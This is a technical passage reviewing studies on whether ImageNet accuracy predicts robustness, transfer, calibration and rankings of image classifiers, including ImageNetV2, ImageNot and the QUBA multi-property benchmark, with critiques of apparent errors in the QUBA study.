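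*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, takes the same fall as evidence that researchers overfitted their designs to the test set. That assumes the new photographs are as hard as the old ones, which two further versions of ImageNetV2 make doubtful. Recht and colleagues drew all three versions from the same pool of photographs and changed only how many of the workers had to agree that an image showed its class:

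| Version | Average share of workers selecting the image | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of selection rule changes accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet CNNs in the study. The first version closely matched the original set in the average share of workers who said an image fit its label (0.73 against 0.71), but it was much harder. With only about ten workers per image, this share is a noisy measure of how clear a photograph is, so two sets can match on it and still differ in difficulty. Accuracies are therefore mainly useful for comparing models on the same images.

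### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to test whether the pattern was specific to rebuilt test sets. They plotted each model's accuracy on images like its training images against its accuracy on different ones. For 219 ImageNet models, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

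The line is straightest on the probit scale, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Recht and colleagues suggest why a line might appear. Suppose each image has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each model has a skill s. If the model's chance of being right depends on its skill minus the image's difficulty, its accuracy is

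accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a bell-curve position back into a percentage. The probit of the accuracy then rises in a straight line with skill on any test set, so the probits on two test sets are also in a straight line with each other.

Suppose the new images lower the probit of every model's accuracy by 0.3. A model with 80% accuracy drops to 71%, and one with 60% drops to 48%. The slope of new accuracy against old is then 1.12, almost the same as Recht and colleagues measured. Harder images alone can therefore produce a slope above 1, so that slope is weaker evidence against mild overfitting than it first appears.

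Comparing probits is more informative. Based on the accuracies in the first table, the probit fell by 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet-5-Large, a difference equivalent to about 1.5 points of accuracy for PNASNet. Mild overfitting or a wider spread of difficulty in the new images could explain this difference. Heavy overfitting would have left a larger gap between the older network and the newer one.

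The linear relation between accuracy on familiar and new data doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on a hospital missing from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on the original test images explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy after random noise was added. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data.

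Even where the line fits well, it mostly describes large differences between models. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested range from 21% to 83% accuracy. PNASNet and NASNet-A are 0.4 points apart on the original images and tied on the new ones, and 10,000 images are too few to show which is more accurate.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

While Recht and colleagues could only look for signs of past overfitting, Fregonara and colleagues deliberately caused it. They used eight architectures on each of five benchmarks: three language tasks, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic set of digit-like signals. They did 30 runs per architecture on each benchmark and trained 30 versions with random settings in each run, for a total of 36,000 models. From each group of 30, they picked one version by its score on the validation data and one by its score on the test data.

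Picking by test score inflated accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, but by up to 2.8 points on the smallest language task. When Fregonara and colleagues picked by test score for every architecture, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of adjacent architectures swapped places on each of the other two. When they did so for only one architecture at a time, 18 of the 40 overtook another architecture.

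The experiment is a much milder case of reuse than ImageNet's history, because random search over 30 settings doesn't learn from earlier attempts, while each generation of ImageNet designs builds on the last. Still, the finding agrees with the ImageNetV2 results and suggests that uneven tuning is a bigger threat to rankings than reuse. A researcher who tunes a new network on the validation set but copies the baseline's score from an old paper gives only the new network the benefit of that tuning.

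### ImageNot

ImageNetV2 keeps ImageNet's classes and uses networks already trained on ImageNet, so it can't show whether the architectures themselves are good only for ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this by building a dataset of the same scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but otherwise as different as possible. They chose nouns from WordNet that are not ImageNet classes. For each noun, they used a language model to pick the web images whose captions best matched its definition. No one checked the labels, and the best network reached only about 50% accuracy.

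They trained seven networks from scratch on ImageNot. The order, from best to worst, was the same as on ImageNet:

EfficientNetV2-L, ConvNeXt-L, ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, VGG-19, ResNet-18, AlexNet

A straight line relating the networks' accuracy on ImageNet to their accuracy on the other data explained 98% of the variation, after an adjustment for the small number of networks. Its slope was 0.46, so a 10-point lead on ImageNet became a lead of about 4.6 points on the other data. The ranking also held on average over 17 kinds of distortion, such as blurring.

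Salaudeen and Hardt knew which ranking to expect and could have kept tuning the networks until they got it. To prevent this, they fixed in advance which settings they could change and gave every network the same number of training runs. This meant leaving out techniques such as augmentation, so some networks probably fell short of their best performance.

The result is strong evidence that a decade of progress on ImageNet did not depend on its particular photographs. It is weaker evidence about how networks with similar accuracy rank, since the seven networks range from AlexNet to designs of the 2020s, and it doesn't cover ViTs.

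### Real-world datasets

Most people who use an ImageNet model need classes other than ImageNet's, so they fine-tune it on their own dataset, which is usually much smaller. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 models, whose ImageNet accuracy ranges from 56.5% to 83.4%, on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes. They tuned the training settings extensively for each model.

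Over all 19 models, higher ImageNet accuracy went with better results. Among models above 70%, most of the benefit disappeared. The last column gives the gain on each dataset's own measure, scaled from 0 to 100, for one extra point of ImageNet accuracy:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas (microscope images of cells) | 28 | 22,582 | 0.29 |
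| Caltech Camera Traps (wild animals) | 15 | 14,071 | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma (skin lesions) | 2 | 46,372 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | 5 | 17,118 | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness (eye scans) | 5 | 2,930 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 21,600 | 0.00 |

A flat line could mean that the task leaves no room for improvement. This is likely for EuroSAT, where most models score around 99%, but it isn't true of the eye scans. With stronger augmentation, larger images and extra training data, Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from both a ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2, which is more accurate on ImageNet, and 0.890 from a ResNet-152. The winner of the public competition reached 0.936 by combining several models and changing the training further, so the score could still improve after better architectures had stopped helping.

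Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, found that the order can even reverse. They generated 500 random CNNs, all needing between 360 and 400 million multiply-adds, and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. For each dataset they calculated the rank correlation between the networks' errors there and their errors on ImageNet. They then repeated the calculation with a cut-down ImageNet that had about as many classes as the dataset:

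| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | With cut-down ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects (museum specimens) | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete (cracks) | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Powerline (power lines in the landscape) | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

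The networks that did best on ImageNet tended to be among the worst on the power-line images. Shallow networks did best on these images, although deeper ones generally do better on ImageNet. The deeper networks also made more errors on their training images, so they were not overfitting. They may have been harder to train on 8,000 images.

### Why the studies disagree

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt's seven networks showed an almost linear relationship between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 accuracy (adjusted R² of 0.93), while Tuggener and colleagues' 500 random CNNs showed a slightly negative correlation. The seven are landmark designs from a decade of progress and differ greatly from one another. The 500 share one basic structure and one computing budget, and differ mainly in how they divide that budget between layers. Tuggener and colleagues also trained the 500 for longer, but the correlation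 didn't improve. Large improvements seem to carry over from one dataset to another, while the best division of a fixed budget depends on the data.

The size of a dataset also affects the ranking, and the number of classes matters more than the number of images. The random CNNs ranked almost identically on ImageNet and on a version with 100 of its classes, but their order on a version with two classes was unrelated. Tuggener and colleagues found that cutting ImageNet to ten classes made its results resemble those on the small datasets much more than cutting it to ten images for each of its 1,000 classes did. This helps to explain why ImageNot, which has 1,000 classes, kept the order so well.

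Whether images come from the web does not fully explain how well ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on them. Fang and colleagues note that Kornblith and others found consistent gains on 12 datasets, all taken from the web, and conclude that ImageNet accuracy is a good guide for web images but a poorer one for many others. However, cell images and museum insects, which look very different from Flickr photographs, show the largest gain and the highest correlation in the two tables.

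Training method can hide an architecture's weaknesses. When Tuggener and colleagues started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, errors on the power-line images fell sharply for all networks and the negative correlation disappeared. Most developers do start from pretrained weights, so rankings are less likely to reverse in practice than one would expect from the −0.44 correlation. The more realistic risk is that higher ImageNet accuracy brings almost no gain on other data, as in four of Fang and colleagues' six datasets.

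Testing on ImageNetV2 involves no new training, which Fang and colleagues see as a basic difference from their own experiment. A classifier labeling new photographs of familiar classes can use only what it learned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lets every model train on the new task, which can make up for a weaker start.

### Better on average, but not alike

A ranking that holds on new data shows that one model is better on average. It leaves open whether two models fail on the same images. How far their mistakes overlap also affects how stable the ranking is. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 78%, with their right answers divided in one of two ways:

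| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | 77% | 3% | 1% | 19% |
| Different models | 68% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

If images that only B gets right are 1.5 times as common in a new dataset, the similar models keep their order, with 3 images that only A gets right and 1.5 that only B gets right. The different models swap places, because the counts are then 12 for A and 15 for B. Mania and Sra explained the straight lines this way, and the ImageNet models they studied were similar in this sense.

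Models trained by other methods fit the pattern less well. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without further training, the networks fell on a separate line. Two zero-shot CLIP models were slightly above the line for models trained on CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy is least reliable for ranking models that are equally accurate but get different images right. For example, a ResNet-50 and a zero-shot CLIP model of equal ImageNet accuracy each get many images right that the other gets wrong, so a modest change in the mix of images could put either one ahead.

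## Scoring 326 models on nine properties

Hesse and colleagues scored the 326 classifiers from their comparison of cost measures on nine properties, of which accuracy is only one. They chose only tests that need no fine-tuning, which kept the computation affordable. The table gives each property's mean and standard deviation over the models, leaving out the top and bottom 10%:

| Property | Measure | Mean | Standard deviation |
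|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Top-1 accuracy on the validation set | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under two attacks, divided by ordinary accuracy | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by ordinary accuracy | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Robustness to other domains | Accuracy on five sets (renditions, sketches, stylised images, edge drawings, silhouettes), divided by ordinary accuracy | 0.57 | 0.15 |
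| Calibration error | Expected calibration error (ECE) combined with a variant, the adaptive calibration error | 0.0045 | 0.0027 |
| Class balance | 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across classes, combined with the same for confidence | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Object focus | 1 minus the background gap of Xiao and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Shape bias | Shape answers as a share of shape and texture answers | 0.31 | 0.08 |
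| Parameters | Number of weights, in millions | 55 | 43 |

The attacks change an image's pixels slightly to make the network misclassify it. The simpler one, FGSM, shifts every pixel value by 8 out of 255 in whichever direction raises the network's error, and PGD does this in ten repeated steps. Properties that combine measures usually use the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product.

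### Matched groups of models

To see what a design or training method changes, Hesse and colleagues compared groups of models that were otherwise as similar as they could find. For CNNs against transformers, they left out CNNs from before 2020 and paired models whose parameter counts differed by less than a million. Each cell gives the averages for the two groups, in the order named in the first column:

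| Groups compared | Models per group | Accuracy | Attacks | Corruption | Other domains | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs, transformers | 46 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.62, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.62 | 0.0048, 0.0046 |
| Supervised, vision-language (zero-shot) | 24 | 0.81, 0.74 | 0.18, 0.10 | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.56, 1.00 | 0.0044, 0.0337 |
| Supervised, pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned | 25 | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.16, 0.24 | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.58, 0.73 | 0.0034, 0.0045 |
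| Supervised, trained on attacked images | 11 | 0.82, 0.74 | 0.12, 0.52 | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.0056, 0.0068 |
| Supervised, semi-supervised (labelled and unlabelled images) | 13 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.13, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.45 | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.0048, 0.0059 |
| Older recipes, A1 recipe | 19 | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.12, 0.47 | 0.50, 0.06 | 0.52, 0.31 | 0.0044, 0.0030 |

CNNs and transformers are about equally accurate, but transformers lose less accuracy on corrupted images and in other domains. Both differences are significant at the 5% level, but the test probably overstates the certainty because the paper's 46 CNNs include some models several times. Training recipes also differ, and many of the CNNs are RegNets from 2020. Vishniakov and colleagues found that ViTs and the newer ConvNeXt performed similarly on average on variants of ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues advise caution about their own comparison.

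Results from a few models may not hold across a broader collection. An earlier study found that training on attacked images improves calibration. Hesse and colleagues found the same when they used similar models, mostly ResNets, with an average ECE of 0.09 after this training and 0.27 without it. But over their more varied group of 11 pairs, the calibration error rose slightly with this training.

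### Near-zero scores on corrupted images

The last row of the table would be alarming if it were correct. Hesse and colleagues report that networks trained with Wightman and colleagues' A1 recipe lose nearly all their accuracy on ImageNet-C, and suggest that long training may overfit them to ordinary photographs.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested ResNet-50s with the same recipes and found no such collapse:

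| ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Ratio | Ratio according to Hesse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 76.2% | 41.1% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| A3 | 77.6% | 41.0% | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 79.8% | 49.0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| A1 | 80.1% | 50.9% | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The two studies agree on the original network and differ about tenfold on the others. The error is probably in the 326-model study, whose results for individual models contain similar oddities. RegNetY-4GF, with ordinary training, scores 0.02 on corruption, while the slightly smaller and larger RegNetY models score 0.55 and 0.57. One possible cause is a difference in how the software prepared the images, and Gavrikov and Keuper warn that inconsistent preparation has spoiled other comparisons of this kind.

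The same problem undermines the conclusion that semi-supervised training harms corruption robustness. The semi-supervised ResNets and ResNeXts all score between 0.05 and 0.08, and they cause the whole drop in the average. The eight EfficientNets in that comparison improved from an average of 0.61 to 0.69. The comparison of CNNs and transformers is less affected, because RegNetY-4GF's score of 0.02 lowers the average of the 46 CNNs by only about 0.01.

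The A1 recipe's gain under attack, from 0.12 to 0.47, is also doubtful. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks including one that doesn't use the network's gradients, the recipe raised the score only from 0.03 to 0.05. Networks trained on attacked images still scored 0.68. AutoAttack is the better guide to whether the recipe makes networks robust, because a network can resist FGSM and PGD merely because its gradients are uninformative.

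### Vision-language models

The vision-language models, CLIP and similar models, score 1.00 in other domains, which means they are about as accurate on drawings and silhouettes as on ordinary photographs. This is partly because some of the five sets use only 16 broad categories, which makes them easier, but vision-language models still do better than the others. Multiplying the group averages gives them an accuracy of about 74% in other domains, compared with 45% for the supervised models. Of the 15 models with the highest accuracy on these sets, 14 are vision-language models. The best of these reaches 87%, while the exception, which was pretrained on a large collection without captions, reaches 79%.

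Their calibration looks far worse than that of the supervised models, but the size of the error suggests a mistake in how the study computed confidence. For each class, the adaptive calibration error sorts the images by the probability that the model gives the class and splits them into groups. It compares the average probability in each group with the share of images that belong to the class, then averages the gaps over all 1,000 classes. Since each image has one label and its probabilities add up to 1, both quantities average 0.001 over the classes, so the average gap can't exceed 0.002.

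A large CLIP ConvNeXt trained on two billion image-caption pairs has a combined calibration error of 0.0370, which is the square root of the product of its ECE and its adaptive error. The adaptive error can be at most 0.002, so the ECE must be at least 0.0370² / 0.002 = 0.68. The model is right on 76% of images, so its average confidence would have to be around 8% or less. Vishniakov and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.017 for a large CLIP ConvNeXt trained on the same number of pairs.

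A likely explanation is a missing constant. CLIP models multiply the similarity between an image and each class name by a learned number, typically about 100, before the softmax. Without it, the 1,000 scores are so close together that every class gets a probability near 0.001. Like temperature scaling, omitting the constant doesn't change the predicted labels.

This would also explain some of the vision-language models' lead on class balance (0.90 against 0.79). Half of that score depends on how much average confidence varies between classes. If accuracy and confidence both have a standard deviation of 0.2 across classes, class balance is 0.80. If confidence is almost the same for every image, its standard deviation is close to 0 and class balance rises to √(0.8 × 1) = 0.89, with no change in the accuracy of any class.

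### What rises with accuracy

Hesse and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between every pair of properties over the 326 models. The last column below translates each correlation into an approximate chance that, of two models picked at random, the more accurate one also has the higher score. The translation assumes that both properties roughly follow bell curves:

| Property | Rank correlation with accuracy | More accurate model also scores higher |
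|---|---|---|
| Object focus | 0.72 | 76% |
| Corruption robustness | 0.62 | 72% |
| Class balance | 0.53 | 68% |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.44 | 65% |
| Robustness to other domains | 0.35 | 62% |
| Parameters | 0.31 | 60% |
| Shape bias | 0.26 | 59% |
| Calibration error | −0.12 | 46% |

The positive correlations between accuracy and robustness are good evidence in favour of accuracy. The robustness scores are already divided by accuracy, so more accurate models tend to keep a larger share of their accuracy when the images change. Most of the other properties also improve together, and the paper concludes that there are few trade-offs between them. More accurate models also have smaller gaps between their best and worst classes, although class balance shares the weakness described above.

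Calibration is the exception, since the more accurate of two models has the lower calibration error only about 54% of the time. Calibration error rises with class balance (correlation 0.49), which fits the idea that low confidence raises both but doesn't prove it.

A correlation over 326 varied models need not hold within one kind of model. Accuracy and shape bias are strongly correlated among CNNs but only weakly among transformers. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the more shape-biased of their 48 ResNet-50s did worse on ordinary photographs. Accuracy still predicted performance on most of their other tests well, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, but not on stylised images or under attack. Accuracy is a useful first estimate of how well a model will handle noise, blur or a new background, but a poor one of whether its confidence is right.

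### The QUBA score

To recommend models, Hesse and colleagues combined the nine properties into a single number, the QUBA score (for "Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy"). They take how far a model is from the mean on each property, in standard deviations, and calculate a weighted average:

QUBA = Σ weight × (score − mean) / standard deviation, divided by the sum of the weights

The score reverses the sign of calibration error and parameter count because lower is better for both. Accuracy, calibration error, class balance and parameter count each have a weight of 1. The three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, and object focus and shape bias have 1/2 each, so that groups of related properties don't dominate. The weights add up to 6. An average model scores about 0.

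Suppose two models are average on everything except accuracy and size:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 (2 above the mean) | 0.83 (1 above) |
| Parameters | 98 million (1 worse than the mean) | 33.5 million (0.5 better) |
| QUBA, default weights | (2 − 1) / 6 = 0.17 | (1 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.25 |
| QUBA, accuracy counted double | (4 − 1) / 7 = 0.43 | (2 + 0.5) / 7 = 0.36 |

Model B wins with the default weights, and model A wins when accuracy counts double.

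These are the five models with the highest scores, and three popular ones for comparison:

| Rank | Model | QUBA | Accuracy | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EVA02-B/14 (transformer) | 1.08 | 0.88 | 87 |
| 2 | Hiera-B-Plus (transformer) | 1.03 | 0.85 | 69 |
| 3 | ConvNeXtV2-B (CNN) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 88 |
| 4 | Hiera-B (transformer) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 51 |
| 5 | EfficientNet-B6, semi-supervised (CNN) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 43 |
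| 124 | ViT-B/16 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 86 |
| 214 | ResNet-50 | −0.31 | 0.76 | 25 |
| 243 | CLIP-L/14 | −0.65 | 0.76 | 427 |

The top five models all learned partly from unlabelled images or from images with their labels withheld. Hesse and colleagues suggest that researchers reconsider using ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 as standard models. ResNet-50 is well calibrated and has fewer parameters than average, but it loses points on accuracy, class balance and robustness to attack.

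### How much the ranking depends on choices

Hesse and colleagues tested how stable the ranking is by recalculating the means and standard deviations five times, each time from 100 randomly chosen models. The resulting rankings of all 326 models had an average rank correlation of 0.97. This suggests that the ranking depends little on the choice of models, but the test kept the weights and the nine measures the same.

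Replacing FGSM and PGD with AutoAttack had a much larger effect. Five different models took the top five places, all of them trained on attacked images and only 73% to 77% accurate. Nearly every other model loses almost all its accuracy under AutoAttack, so the standard deviation of the scores shrinks from 0.11 to 0.03. A network that keeps 70% of its accuracy is then about 22 standard deviations above the mean, enough to outweigh its other scores even at a weight of 1/3. Hesse and colleagues reply that users can lower the weight, and they take the result as a sign that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark.

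The default measures have the same problem with extreme values. A model with no parameters would be only 1.3 standard deviations better than average in parameter count, but a model can be any number of standard deviations worse. The large SigLIP 2 model, with 882 million parameters, is 19 standard deviations worse. That count includes its text network, which has to run only once for the 1,000 class names. Its parameter count and doubtful calibration error put it last of the 326 models, although its accuracy is 82%. The version of BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels is second to last, with an accuracy of 46%.

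Class balance raises the overall scores of the two Hiera models. Both score 0.93 on it, more than seven standard deviations above the mean by the rounded figures, and Hiera-B-Plus's other strengths and weaknesses roughly cancel out. Its calibration error is almost three times the average, so low confidence may have helped its class balance too.

The near-zero corruption scores also affect the final ranking. The A1 version of ResNet-50 is four points more accurate than the original but has a lower QUBA score, −0.43 compared with −0.31. Replacing A1's corruption score with the ratio from Gavrikov and Keuper's results would raise its QUBA score by about 0.14, making it roughly equal to the original's.

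### Dividing by ordinary accuracy

Dividing a model's accuracy on changed images by its ordinary accuracy separates how much accuracy it loses from how good it is overall. But this score can rank a weak model above a better one. If two models both classify 40% of corrupted images correctly, and their ordinary accuracies are 60% and 80%, their robustness scores are 0.67 and 0.50.

A model can have a higher robustness score but lower accuracy on images from other domains. AlexNet scores 0.57 in other domains and ResNet-50 scores 0.50, but multiplying each score by the model's ordinary accuracy gives 32% for AlexNet and 38% for ResNet-50. The small CLIP-B/32 scores 1.12 and the large SigLIP 2 scores 1.06, but their actual accuracies on those images are about 71% and 87%. In these comparisons, ResNet-50 and SigLIP 2 are the better choices for classifying sketches, despite their lower robustness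 scores.

The opposite bias is also possible. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet keeps 78% of its accuracy and PNASNet-5-Large keeps 87%, even though both lie close to the line fitted to all the models. A fairer measure of robustness is a model's distance above or below such a line, which Tu and colleagues calculated for CLIP. For choosing a model, plain accuracy on the kind of images it will classify is more useful than either measure.

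Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that each measure is only a proxy for its property, and that other tests might lead to different conclusions. They treat a high shape bias as good by convention, but let users reduce or reverse its weight. When they doubled the weight of one property or group at a time, the top five models stayed fairly similar, except that the Hiera models dominated when class balance counted double. Their project page has an interactive plot and a table in which users can filter the models and compare any two properties without combining them into a score.
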